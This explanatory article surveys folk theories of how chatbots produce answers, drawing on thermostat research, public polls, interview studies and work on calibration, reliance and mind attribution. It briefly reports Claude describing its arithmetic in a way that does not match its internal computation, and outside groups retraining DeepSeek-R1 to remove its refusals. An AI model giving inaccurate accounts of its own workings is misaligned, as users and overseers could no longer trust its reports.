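# What people believe chatbots know, and how those beliefs shape trust, use and regulation

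## What is a folk theory, and how does a chatbot actually produce an answer?

An AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. Its core is a large language model (LLM), a network of billions of adjustable numbers that produces text piece by piece from patterns it acquired in training. Few users have studied how chatbots work, but they all have to decide what to ask and whether to believe the reply, so they need some picture of how the program produces its answers. They may believe that it looks the answer up, thinks it over as a person would, or strings together words that sound likely. An informal picture of this kind is called a folk theory. Psychologists and software designers study folk theories because people act on them, and someone with a mistaken one may trust a chatbot when it is unreliable.

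### Two theories of a thermostat

The standard example of a folk theory comes from *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986). Kempton asked householders in Michigan how their thermostats worked and how they used them. He called a belief "folk" if a group shares it and its members got it from everyday experience or from each other rather than from textbooks or controlled experiments. He called it a "theory" if it uses abstractions that carry over to similar cases, lets people predict what will happen, and guides what they do.

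Some of Kempton's informants held what he named the feedback theory, in which the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold the target set on the dial. Since the furnace runs at one speed, turning the dial up higher makes the furnace run longer but doesn't warm the house any faster. Others held the valve theory, in which the dial works like a tap and a higher setting makes more heat flow. Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, compared the dial to a car's gas pedal. Heating engineers regard the feedback theory as simplified but right, and the valve theory as wrong.

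The wrong theory was common. Two of the twelve people in Kempton's detailed interviews held it in full and at least three more held part of it. In a Welsh study of 38 houses, 62% of residents thought that turning the thermostat up full would warm a cold house sooner. Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least some of the valve theory, but the figure was rough because nobody had run a national survey.

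The valve theory also worked tolerably well. Valve theorists turn the dial up on colder days, which is pointless according to the feedback theory, but in many houses the draughty rooms do get colder in such weather and the extra heat helps. People who come in from the cold still feel cold after the air reaches its target, because the walls and furniture warm more slowly, so overshooting for a while is sensible. Higher settings also burn more fuel, as the valve theory predicts, although the real reason is that a warmer house loses more heat through its shell. One informant's husband reasoned from the correct feedback theory but wrongly concluded that turning the heat down at night saved nothing, because the furnace would have to reheat the whole house in the morning. The valve theory's main drawbacks are constant fiddling with the dial and wasted fuel when people forget to turn it back down.

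Bill said he was ignorant about thermostats, but he described a complete theory of how they work. During the interview he even worked out a feedback explanation for why his parents' furnace switched itself on at night. Seven months later he told Kempton that he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old habits. Kempton observed that experts tend to judge a folk theory by how easily added detail would turn it into their own. He preferred to judge it by whether it is useful to the people who hold it, which is also a good test for folk theories about chatbots.

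Social media feeds are a harder case because users cannot see the algorithm that ranks the posts. *First I "like" it, then I hide it* drew on interviews with 40 Facebook users to identify ten folk theories of how the News Feed chose what to show. *What's the Folk Theory?* (French and Hancock, 2017) collected metaphors for the Facebook and Twitter feeds from 3,375 people, then used a second sample to group them statistically into underlying theories. People often hold several such theories at once. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) suggests that when no single theory accounts for everything a feed does, users keep several and pick whichever fits after the fact. Chatbots encourage the same habit because different theories are right about different parts of them.

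A folk theory differs from a mental model, which is one user's working picture of one particular system. A mental model becomes a folk theory when many people share it. Mind attribution means crediting a system with mental capacities such as knowing, intending or feeling, and it can accompany a good theory or a bad one. Informants who held the feedback theory, which is also the engineers' theory, talked of the thermostat "feeling" cold, and Kempton inferred that they pictured a little person with a switch. Bill's mistaken theory involved only pedals and hydraulics.

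### From question to answer

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, offers a deliberately small version of the engineers' theory of a chatbot, built on four distinctions: between a model's training and the product people use; between the range of things a model could output and the answer it gives on one occasion; between three kinds of memory; and between competence at tasks and agency. They are easiest to follow in the order they arise as a chatbot produces an answer.

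Training begins with text. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* puts its datasets at trillions of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually came next would have got a higher probability. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the true next token. The penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01, so it is much larger for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training the network fills the gap more or less at random,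 and later it favours "right", "around" or "back".

This stage produces a set of weights, not a library of documents. OpenAI describes its models as "learning machines, not databases", which is mostly fair but slightly too simple. As Lin points out, models can reproduce snippets of their training text word for word, especially boilerplate and famous passages, even if most of what they write recombines patterns from many sources.

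A network that has only been through this stage continues text, which does not always mean answering a question. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) describes how developers of early chatbots got round this by placing a hidden passage before the user's question. The combined text read like the transcript of a conversation with a knowledgeable assistant, so the likeliest continuation was a helpful reply. Developers now rely much more on further training. They train the network on sample requests with good responses, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns people's preferences among answers into a reward signal and shifts the network's weights toward the kind of answer people prefer. For mathematics and programming, where software can check the result, the reward can come from that check.

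All of this alters the same weights that hold what the model learned from text, which is why Lin objects to describing safety training as a removable filter over a neutral model. Lin's example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose political censorship is partly in the weights and partly in filters on the company's servers. Because the company published the weights, outside groups could retrain the model to answer questions it had refused, and the retrained model kept its reasoning ability.

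When a user types a question, the product assembles an input: the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents it has fetched, and the question. The model returns a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer *y* of *n* tokens, given the input *x*, is the product of the steps:

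$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The software can be designed to always take the most likely token, or to draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. Suppose "right" has a probability of 60%, "around" 30% and "back" 10%. A temperature of 0.5 squares these numbers and rescales them, which gives 78%, 20% and 2%. A temperature above 1 makes them more even. Lin distinguishes between the distribution a model has learned and the single sample a user sees, which explains why the same question can bring different answers on different days. A user who concludes from one bad answer that the model "doesn't know", or from one good answer that it does, is relying on a single sample.

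Many current models also write out a long stretch of working, token by token, before the reply. The product can also treat some of the output as a command. If the model produces a search query or a piece of code, the software runs it and adds the result to the input, and the model continues from there. Fetching documents in this way is called retrieval, and it can change performance a great deal without changing the weights. Lin cites a test on questions about recent facts in which retrieval raised the accuracy of GPT-4 by between 32.6% and 49.0%. GPT-4 is an old model now, but the test compared the same model with and without search, so the result does not date the way a single score does. The lookup theory of chatbots is therefore partly true of a product with search switched on, but much less true of the model inside it.

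A chatbot's memory can be divided in a similar way. Lin calls the information in the weights parametric memory. It is a lossy compression of the training text and does not change during ordinary use. Contextual memory is whatever the current input contains, and it lasts only while the material fits in that input. External memory covers the logs, user profiles and document stores that the company keeps outside the model and feeds back into the input when the product requires them. A chatbot that greets a returning user by name is usually using a stored note. The earlier chat did not change its weights, although the company may use the logs to train a later model.

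Lin's last distinction is between competence and agency. A system's ability to summarise, translate and reason through problems well does not by itself show that it has beliefs, desires or feelings. Lin uses the four distinctions to clear up six common misconceptions, each of which starts from something true.

| Misconception | What is true in it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| It is just autocomplete, or a "stochastic parrot" | Training starts with next-token prediction | Further training, tools and search change what the product can do |
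| It gives the average of the internet | Training favours common patterns | Bland answers come largely from product settings, and other prompts and settings bring out rarer text |
| It just memorises its training data | Models do repeat some passages verbatim | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
| It remembers everything about me, or it remembers nothing | Weights stay fixed during use, while products may keep records | What counts is where a given product stores information and when it reuses it |
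| Safety training is a removable filter | Some products do add outside filters | Post-training rewrites the weights themselves |
| It thinks like a human, or it understands nothing | Models do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Skill at tasks does not settle the question of agency |

### Experts have folk theories too

Lin uses "folk" to describe a way of explaining, regardless of how educated the speaker is. Several well-known slogans about chatbots began with scholars and professional writers. "Stochastic parrots" began as shorthand in a broad critique of very large models, their data and their social harms. The writer Ted Chiang's "blurry JPEG of the web" was an analogy about compression, and the philosophers who called ChatGPT a bullshit generator were using Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of the word, meaning indifference to truth. Each claim was limited at first, and became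 a folk theory when people dropped the limits and reused it as a general account of what chatbots are and could ever be. "Proto-agent" and "superhuman reasoner", which credit chatbots with more ability, became folk theories in the same way, and Lin finds similar slips in the AI policies of academic publishers.

Work inside the models makes trouble for both camps. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports how its researchers followed the computations in one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it wrote a rhyming couplet. They expected it to improvise until the last word. They found that it had already activated candidate rhymes, "rabbit" among them, before starting the second line, and when they suppressed the "rabbit" representation it wrote a line ending in "habit". Someone who holds that the program is "just autocomplete" would hardly predict that.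 But the researchers also watched the model add 36 and 59. Internally one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another fixed its last digit. Asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as in a school textbook. Anyone who takes a chatbot for a mind reporting on its own thinking would have believed it. (The method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and the company was studying its own product.)

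Lin's account seems inconsistent. Lin states that these systems lack human-like understanding, unified beliefs and consciousness, but concludes that the framework leaves open whether they genuinely understand or possess agency. The argument supports only the second position. Facts about weights, sampling and memory layers don't settle the philosophical question, and a reader can accept the other three distinctions, which concern engineering, without taking a side on it.

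### Knowledge and confidence

Shanahan allows that a model contains knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does. If a friend and a chatbot both reply that Burundi lies south of Rwanda, it is harmless to say that both knew it, much as people say that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park. But the friend can consult a map, ask someone or go and look, and can change his mind as a result. A model on its own estimates which words tend to follow others, and it cannot check them against the world.

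Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, clarified that words like "belief" fit some systems better than others, and fit better as a system gains ways of finding things out, such as vision, web search, the ability to run code or a body. He rejected the view, which readers had taken from his 2022 argument, that chatbots are mere next-word predictors and could never have beliefs. Today's leading chatbots have vision, web search and the ability to run code, so by his standard his earlier caution applies to them less strictly than to the simple question-answerer he had in mind.

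*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three signals of a model's confidence: the probabilities it assigns to its tokens, the confidence it states when asked ("I am 80% sure"), and its behaviour, such as hedging or declining to answer. Users normally see only the wording of the answer. The signals can disagree, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) adds that which one looks more accurate can depend on how researchers run the comparison, even when the answers are identical.

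Researchers grade any such signal on calibration and discrimination. A signal is well calibrated if its confidence matches the share of answers that are right, so that 70% of answers given with 70% confidence are correct. It discriminates well if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that gave every answer 70% confidence and was right 70% of the time would have perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its confidence would not help a user decide which answers to check.

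Base models, which have not yet been trained on human preferences, are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that preference training worsens calibration even as accuracy improves, and that most benchmarks encourage bluffing because "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. They found no calibration figures in the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

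Something like an internal sense of confidence does exist. In the Claude study, a circuit that is on by default makes the model decline to answer, and a feature for familiar names switches it off. When a name is familiar but the model has nothing else on the person, the circuit can still switch off, and the model then invents a plausible answer (a hallucination). Such signals don't necessarily track the truth well. In tests on Google's Gemma 3 27B, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that the internal state just before an answer separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.59, where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Much stronger models are available, and they may well do better.

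Trust is a user's attitude toward a system, which researchers measure by asking about it, while reliance is behaviour, which they measure by whether a person acts on what the system tells them. The distinction goes back to *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which argued that trust guides reliance when a machine is too complicated to understand fully. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) stresses that the two do not always match. A programmer who accepts insecure code from a chatbot has over-relied on it, whatever she would say about her trust in AI in a survey. Underreliance is the opposite mistake of rejecting a correct answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. This is hard in medicine, where most people cannot check the reply. *Beyond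 "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) suggests that for health questions the important decision may come earlier, when a person decides whether to ask a chatbot at all.

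## How do people think chatbots get their answers?

Most Americans know what a chatbot does, but far fewer know how it produces a reply. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults multiple-choice questions about this. They weighted the answers to match the national population, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points, and released the full dataset. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a reanalysis of that dataset, reports that 86% of respondents correctly chose the statement that chatbots write and answer questions with text. When asked what an AI system does when it responds to a prompt, only 28% picked the option closest to engineers' own explanation, "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned".

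The most common choice, at 45%, was "looking up the exact answer in a database". Another 21% thought the system follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing next-word guessing and 44% choosing the database.

These four shares add up to 100%, so they include people who had no idea and guessed. Random guessing would give the next-word option 25%, which is within the margin of error of its 28%. The 6% who chose the hidden writer put a rough upper limit on guessing. If nobody sincerely believed in the hidden writer and guessers split evenly over the four options, about 24% of the sample guessed, and the shares who meant their answers are nearer 39% for the database, 22% for the next-word option and 15% for the script. The database theory leads on any reasonable assumption, but some of the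 28% probably chose the right answer by chance.

Another question asked how AI systems learn to write. 39% correctly chose reading huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written rules for writing and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. College graduates and frequent users were more likely to answer correctly. Since 39% were right about training and 28% about answering, at least 11% of the sample knew that the system had learned from text but misdescribed how it replies. Someone could hold both beliefs by imagining that the text went into the database.

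The public has more experience with chatbots now than Searchlight's respondents had. About 30% of those respondents used chatbots at least sometimes and 42% had never tried one, whereas Pew Research Center (2026) reports that about half of US adults use chatbots and roughly one in four do so daily. More use probably won't spread the engineers' theory by itself. Users in the Searchlight sample may have been slightly more likely than other respondents to hold that theory, but a large difference would have shown up in the poll, even with a margin of error of around six points for users alone.

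### Knowing that a chatbot can be wrong

Searchlight also asked what it means for an AI to hallucinate. About half (51%) knew that it means making things up. Another 21% thought it means the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it means the AI is overwhelmed by too many questions. Non-users were right more often than users (52% to 49%), but the gap is too small to be meaningful.

Much of that ignorance seems to be about the word "hallucinating" rather than the possibility of errors. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 2,519 US adults from October 2025. Only 39.7% agreed that they knew what people mean when they say AI is hallucinating, but 65.6% agreed that AI may give a wrong answer to a factual question, and 74.4% that even a definitive answer might be wrong. Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever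 statement they are shown, which may inflate these figures. But that tendency can't explain why 67.6% *disagreed* that an AI connected to the internet will never make things up.

If the two samples are comparable, at least one adult in eight both believes that chatbots look up answers in a database and expects them to make errors, because the shares holding each view (45% and 67.6%) add up to more than 100%. The two views are compatible, since databases can contain mistakes and out-of-date records. *How do people think AI works?* argues that people who picture a lookup will take the answers for verified facts. That is a plausible guess, but the poll didn't measure behaviour.

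### Where the theories come from

In *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) ran focus groups with laypeople and found that their theories about chatbots covered how chatbots work and where their knowledge comes from, what characteristics they have, and what users can expect from them. Participants formed these theories by interpreting terms they had come across, such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own use of chatbots, and comparing chatbots with familiar objects.

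Kempton's thermostat owners also relied on experience and analogy, and both can mislead. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) describes interviews with 19 chatbot users, some of whom drew diagrams of what they thought happened to their input. One woman believed that ChatGPT had adapted its model to her personally, because its replies got much better as a conversation went on. She was right that the replies improved, but the likelier cause is that the model had more of the conversation in its input each time.

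When people compare a chatbot to a familiar technology, they carry over their opinion of that technology. In *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* (2024), schoolchildren described ChatGPT as an advanced Alexa or as something like Google, and one wondered why anyone would pay for it when Google is free. Some also expected it to be right because calculators have given right answers for many years. One girl was shocked when ChatGPT got a sum wrong, because she had thought that was impossible.

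Chatbot users also hear technical terms in everyday use, which thermostat owners mostly did not. Some of these terms, such as "learning", already have an ordinary meaning, so a person who hears that chatbots learn may reasonably conclude that they learn from each conversation, as a pupil would.

People also take hints from a product's design. For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people, mostly students at King's College London, use the Copilot chatbot built into Microsoft's Edge browser. The participants thought aloud as they researched the health effects of a cooking ingredient and planned a day out. Most commonly, they believed that Copilot runs a web search on the prompt and then summarises the results. This was a reasonable belief, because Copilot displayed messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants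 near Soho" before it replied. The interviewers had also begun each session by asking Copilot for the day's weather, to show that it had live information. Because both cues suggested a web search, the study is better evidence that people interpret such cues sensibly than that most people believe chatbots search the web for their answers.

### What each theory predicts

The same few theories turn up in almost every study, whatever the method. In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, eight of the 19 participants thought of ChatGPT as a "super searcher" that looks for keywords on the internet or in a database and combines what it finds. Six, all with technical backgrounds, thought that a single trained model produces each word from the words before it. Four had hardly any theory beyond text going in, something happening and text coming out. One called the process "some kinds of magic I don't know".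 Searchlight's list of options also includes the theory that chatbots follow a script, which few interviewees describe. The list omits a theory that does come up in interviews, that a chatbot reads, understands and remembers as a person does.

The most useful way to compare these theories is by what they lead people to expect. Most studies group the belief that chatbots look up answers in a database with the belief that they search the live web, but it helps to separate the two because they lead to different expectations about how current an answer will be.

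| Theory | Why answers go wrong | When answers change | Where an answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | The entry is missing, mistaken or old | When somebody updates the entry | A stored record |
| Live search engine | The web pages are wrong, biased or sponsored, or the query was poor | When the web changes | The pages it links to |
| Script | Nobody wrote a reply for this question | When programmers rewrite it | The company's staff |
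| Person-like knower | It misremembered, misread or misled | When it learns something, perhaps from this conversation | What it has read and understood |
| Word guesser | Likely-sounding words can be false on any topic | Each time, because of chance, and more broadly after new training | No single source |

Copilot users who thought it found its answers by searching applied what they knew about search engines. They agreed that popularity decides which information appears, but differed on whether popularity meant the top-ranked results, the pages with the most traffic, the claims that occur most often across all sources, or the answers that earlier users had liked. Several suspected that companies could pay to have their pages cited. They also assumed that Copilot favours Microsoft's own sites, but this bothered them much less because they saw it as ordinary business.

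The worry about outdated answers fits both lookup theories. *Where Information Comes From*, by the research organisation Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), draws on interviews in the United States and India with people who used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news. They shared their screens to show how they used chatbots. Many feared outdated or partial information. One had asked for a college football schedule and got the previous year's. Interviewees noticed such problems because they already knew the topic, and they responded by asking again more precisely.

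The script theory describes older customer-service chatbots quite well, since they match a question to a prepared reply. Memories of those chatbots may explain its 21%. In the October 2025 survey, 41.5% at least somewhat agreed with a similar idea, that generative AI systems can only do what humans tell them to do, and 33.3% disagreed. A person who agrees with that idea would expect a human to have chosen every reply.

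CNTI's interviewees often talked of chatbots "thinking", "reading" and "knowing". For some this was shorthand, but it shaped what others expected. They assumed that a chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, as a research assistant would have, and that its summary was therefore accurate. Many interviewees disliked the news media but were forgiving of chatbots. When a chatbot got something wrong, they corrected it gently and let it try again, which isn't possible with a printed article.

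People can interpret the same odd reply differently depending on how they think a chatbot works, and those whose theory allows for nonsense find it easier to dismiss. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises a study by Rapp and colleagues of how users react when ChatGPT produces nonsense. Users with a computer-science background or a lot of practice took it for an error and moved on. Novices thought the program was acting on its own, which they found uncanny and which fed a general fear of AI.

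People who agree on how a chatbot produces its answers can still disagree on whether it learns from what they type. In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, eight participants thought the company uses people's input only to judge which answers are good, while ten thought the input becomes training data that can influence later answers. The super searchers split evenly between these views, four and four, but five of the six participants who described next-word prediction expected their words to be used in training. This matters for privacy because models can memorise and repeat text from their training data. One woman who thought her input was used only to judge answers couldn't see how a zip code she typed could appear in someone else's answer.

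Few people rely on only one of the explanations in the table. *GenAI-101* (Rismanchian, Babar and Doroudi, 2025) surveyed 568 US undergraduates in spring 2024, with 14 knowledge questions and 17 questions about how likely a chatbot was to succeed at a task, and used a clustering algorithm to group students who gave similar answers. One group, 28% of the sample, said a chatbot gets multiplications wrong because it works step by step, like a human, and makes mistakes along the way, but thought it writes code by searching a database for the best match. These students also rated success "very likely" on most of the tasks. The children who compared ChatGPT with Alexa, Google and calculators mixed theories in a similar way. Psychologists call such a mixture, whose parts may contradict each other, a pastiche model.

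Students who knew more about the technology overestimated it less often. For each one-unit increase on the knowledge scale, roughly one standard deviation, the share of tasks on which a student overestimated it was about six percentage points lower. The survey can't show that knowledge caused the difference. The researchers scored the students' expectations against the performance of ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's chatbot in March 2024. Frequent users knew slightly more than others, but they overestimated the technology slightly more than less frequent users with the same level of knowledge.

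### Prompts, blame and repeated questions

Almost every participant in the Copilot study had a strategy for writing prompts, and the strategies contradicted each other. Some wrote as much detail as they could because they thought a detailed question would get a detailed answer. Others broke the task into short prompts because they thought Copilot missed details in long ones. Others wrote as they would to a person because they expected Copilot to respond like one. They had learned these methods from trial and error, friends and social media, and none mentioned guidance from the companies that make chatbots. One participant regularly searched social media for ready-made prompts.

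Conflicting strategies can survive for a long time because a chatbot usually gives a decent answer to any reasonable prompt, so each user sees their own method succeed. Some methods may also suit some tasks better than others. Kempton's valve theorists were in much the same position, since the house did get warmer when they turned up the thermostat.

Seymour and colleagues found that participants frequently blamed themselves when Copilot failed to return what they wanted, thinking a more specific or more careful prompt would have worked. Sometimes it would have, but a user who blames every failure on wording will keep rewriting the question when it would be more sensible to look elsewhere. A minority of the wider population holds a version of this belief. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 18% agreed that AI will always tell the truth if the prompt is well written, and 31% neither agreed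 nor disagreed.

Participants thought that rewording a question would change the answer. Many also thought that asking it again later in the same words would bring the same answer, as long as the sources hadn't changed. This belief follows from the search theory, but it is wrong because the model usually picks its words partly at random. The mistake matters because repeating a question is one of the easiest ways to check an answer. If the answer changes, the user learns that it was shaky, but someone who expects a fixed answer has no reason to ask twice. A few participants had noticed the variation and saw the answer they got as partly a matter of luck.

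### Citations as proof

Many chatbots now attach links to their responses, and people who think chatbots look up their answers assume the answers came from those links. In the Copilot study, participants worried less about hallucinations when they saw citations, whatever website the citations pointed to, and most felt no need to open them.

One participant asked Copilot about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and thought a citation looked reliable because it seemed to come from Britain's National Health Service. When the interviewer asked what the page was about, it turned out to advertise SAGE & THYME, a training course on how to talk to people in distress. The participant was confused, then decided that the health claim was probably still correct because it sounded logical, but admitted that the irrelevant link raised some doubt. In the transcripts, the researchers found that bad citations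 looked just as plausible as errors in the answers themselves. A badly chosen citation can therefore falsely reassure readers, who will discover the problem only if they click on it.

CNTI's interviewees in the US and India behaved in much the same way. They looked over the list of sources, judged the answer by the names on it and moved on. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". An Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library" of information stored by humans. Others assumed that an answer with links to several viewpoints must be neutral. Only one person, an American, asked how much each source had contributed to the answer.

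These groups are small, and interviews don't measure how common a habit is. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) has survey figures on a related case, the AI-written answers that search engines show. Among people who had seen them, 33% said they always or often click the links, 37% sometimes and 28% rarely or never. Half said they trust such answers, partly because the AI combines a vast amount of information. The clicking figures are self-reported, and the true rate could well be lower.

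CNTI found that people who do check tend to do so because the answer contradicted what they already thought or because the stakes were high, as with legal rights. Wrong answers that agree with a user's assumptions on an everyday matter thus get the least scrutiny. Many of the Copilot users checked with a search engine, even though they thought Copilot had got its answer from one. CNTI's interviewees most often compared two chatbots. Agreement between chatbots is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reference works, because two models that learned from much the same text, or that retrieve the same web page, can easily repeat the same mistake.

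### Who is behind the answer?

Some folk theories concern the company behind a chatbot and what happens to users' data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, asked 21 Americans aged 18 to 62 to go through the steps of booking a New York hotel with Google's Gemini and with ChatGPT. Gemini used Google's own hotel service, while ChatGPT used a plugin from the travel company Expedia. The participants then drew where they thought their data had gone.

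The 21 participants' drawings of Gemini fell into four types. Four people saw the chatbot as the key player, which collects the information and deals with Google to complete the booking. Four saw it as a medium through which they were dealing with Google. Four thought Gemini and Google were the same thing. The other nine saw the chatbot as an agent that passes requests directly to the hotel service, and they left Google out of their drawings. For ChatGPT, all 21 drew the chatbot as an agent and left out OpenAI.

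Participants' trust varied with their drawings. Those who equated Gemini with Google trusted or distrusted it as they did Google. One participant refused to give it payment details because of Google's privacy record, and another was comfortable because she knew the company. Those who saw Gemini as a key player did not extend their trust in Google to it. Overall, participants trusted ChatGPT's arrangement more and worried about it less, although two companies handled their data instead of one. Wang and colleagues point out that people usually trust a company's own services more than outside ones.

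The study is limited in what it can show about real bookings because ChatGPT couldn't complete a hotel booking at the time, even with the plugin. Participants stopped before submitting a request, and the researchers showed them a screenshot of a successful confirmation. Participants still produced confident diagrams of a transaction that hadn't taken place, much as Bill did with his thermostat.

### Is the "correct" answer correct?

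The 28% who chose next-word guessing agreed with the engineers about how a model produces text. But as a full account of a chatbot, their answer is close to the first misconception on Lin's list, that a chatbot is just autocomplete. "Guessing" is also a poor word because it suggests low confidence, and a model may assign its next word a probability of 99%.

Scholars disagree about how much the next-word description explains, even for the model alone. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) examines the strong claim that surface patterns, such as how often words occur together, ultimately account for everything a model does. The paper tests models on tasks in the style of invented languages and argues that, if their answers keep shifting in the direction that a grasp of meaning predicts, surface patterns become a less and less convincing explanation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) objects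 that the parrot argument would also apply to image-recognition systems, which learn from patterns too, yet researchers commonly accept that those systems represent features of the world. Neither paper denies that chatbots produce text one token at a time, but both deny that this fact tells a user what a chatbot can and can't do.

The belief that chatbots look up their answers has become more accurate, because some now search the web. In *How does AI chat change search behaviors?* (2023), people used an AI chat tool placed beside a web search engine. Some had no idea where its replies came from, and several guessed that it was summarising the top search results, which was mostly incorrect or incomplete. The London students made the same guess about Copilot, and it was close to the truth, because Copilot searches with Microsoft's Bing and gives the results to the model. Many people now see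 answers produced from search results. According to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 60% of US adults say they read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

Searchlight's question had no option for a system that searches the web and then writes a reply from what it finds. A respondent who knew chatbots mainly through search summaries would probably have picked the database as the closest option. The 45% who chose it therefore include both people who imagine a store of finished answers, which is wrong for any current chatbot, and people who were describing a search feature they had seen. The poll doesn't show how large each group is.

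Marking schemes for such surveys also go out of date quickly. In the student survey by Rismanchian and colleagues, 44% of those who used ChatGPT-3.5 thought it very likely to know who had won the 2024 Super Bowl. The researchers were right to mark this as an overestimate, because that model had no internet access and its training text ended before the game. A student who expects the same of a chatbot with web search today is right, even if the student's theory of how chatbots work hasn't changed. CNTI tells its readers that chatbots answer from patterns and algorithms and not from reasoning, but that theory is contested and hard to reconcile with models that write out long chains of working before they reply.

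Asking people what they expect to happen avoids much of this problem. The statement that an internet-connected AI will never make things up is false whether or not the model uses search, and a person can reject it without knowing what a token is. Expectations are also closer to what people do. The Copilot users who described a web search followed by a summary were nearly right about how it works, but most still assumed the footnotes supported the text.

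## Do people think a chatbot has a mind, and does that change how far they trust it?

Psychologists use a different kind of questionnaire from Searchlight's to study the belief that a chatbot is a person-like knower. They ask people how far a chatbot has each of several mental capacities, such as planning, remembering and feeling fear, and treat high ratings as evidence that people attribute a mind to it.

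### Thinking without feeling

People credit chatbots with some mental capacities more than others. To study this, researchers look for capacities whose ratings rise and fall together. If the people who credit a chatbot with hope also tend to credit it with relief, both ratings probably reflect one underlying opinion. For *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults in summer 2024 to rate ChatGPT on 20 capacities, from 1 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). The ratings fell into two groups. "Intelligence", which covers capacities such as reasoning, memory and planning, averaged 59, while "experience", which covers feelings such as happiness, guilt and fear, averaged 12.

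Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, found much the same split with 40 capacities and a seven-point scale. Cognitive capacities averaged 4.6, emotional ones 1.8 and physiological ones 1.1, almost the lowest possible score. The emotional group also includes holding beliefs and having intentions, while the cognitive group includes knowing things and doing computations. Philosophers usually treat knowing something as a way of believing it, but these respondents rated the two quite differently. Many of them probably meant "know" in the sense in which, as Shanahan allowed, an encyclopedia contains knowledge.

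When Colombatto and colleagues also asked directly about consciousness, 43% of participants chose 1, meaning that ChatGPT clearly has no conscious experiences, and 57% chose a higher number. The researchers accurately describe the 57% as attributing some possibility of consciousness to ChatGPT, but the median answer was 6 out of 100. Summaries of such surveys can be much stronger. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) cites two surveys, one of which used the same question, as finding that most participants claimed ChatGPT was conscious, though an answer of 6 out of 100 is hardly such a claim.

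### Saying it and meaning it

People can also rate a chatbot's mind highly as shorthand, without believing it has one. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) sets out rules for labelling conversations between users and an AI. Under these rules, "Do you know...?" followed by a request for information doesn't count as crediting the AI with a mind, but "Do you know me?" does. "I like talking to you" doesn't count either, because it describes only the speaker's feelings. Such rules can sort sentences reliably, but they can't show whether a person who typed "you understand me" believed it.

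Peters, a philosopher, lists ten attitudes that might lie behind the sentence "the chatbot is conscious", ranging from pretence to delusion. As an example of pretence, the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, has marketed it as an "empathetic friend" while a help page stated that it is not sentient. A survey respondent may give the answer that seems expected, and a member of a fan forum may call the chatbot conscious to show loyalty to the group. Other users play along in imagination, as people do with cartoon characters, or treat the chatbot as conscious as a precaution, without judging that it is. Half-belief and full belief fall between these attitudes and delusion.

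To tell these attitudes apart, a researcher would need to know whether people use the claim in their own reasoning and decisions, and whether they keep it when they meet evidence against it. A single rating on a scale doesn't measure either of these. Questionnaires also miss attitudes that people don't know they have. Peters gives the example of a user who sincerely denies that chatbots are conscious but feels guilty after insulting one. Such mismatches may be common. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users consistently ascribe beliefs and goals to artificial systems while acknowledging that the systems have none.

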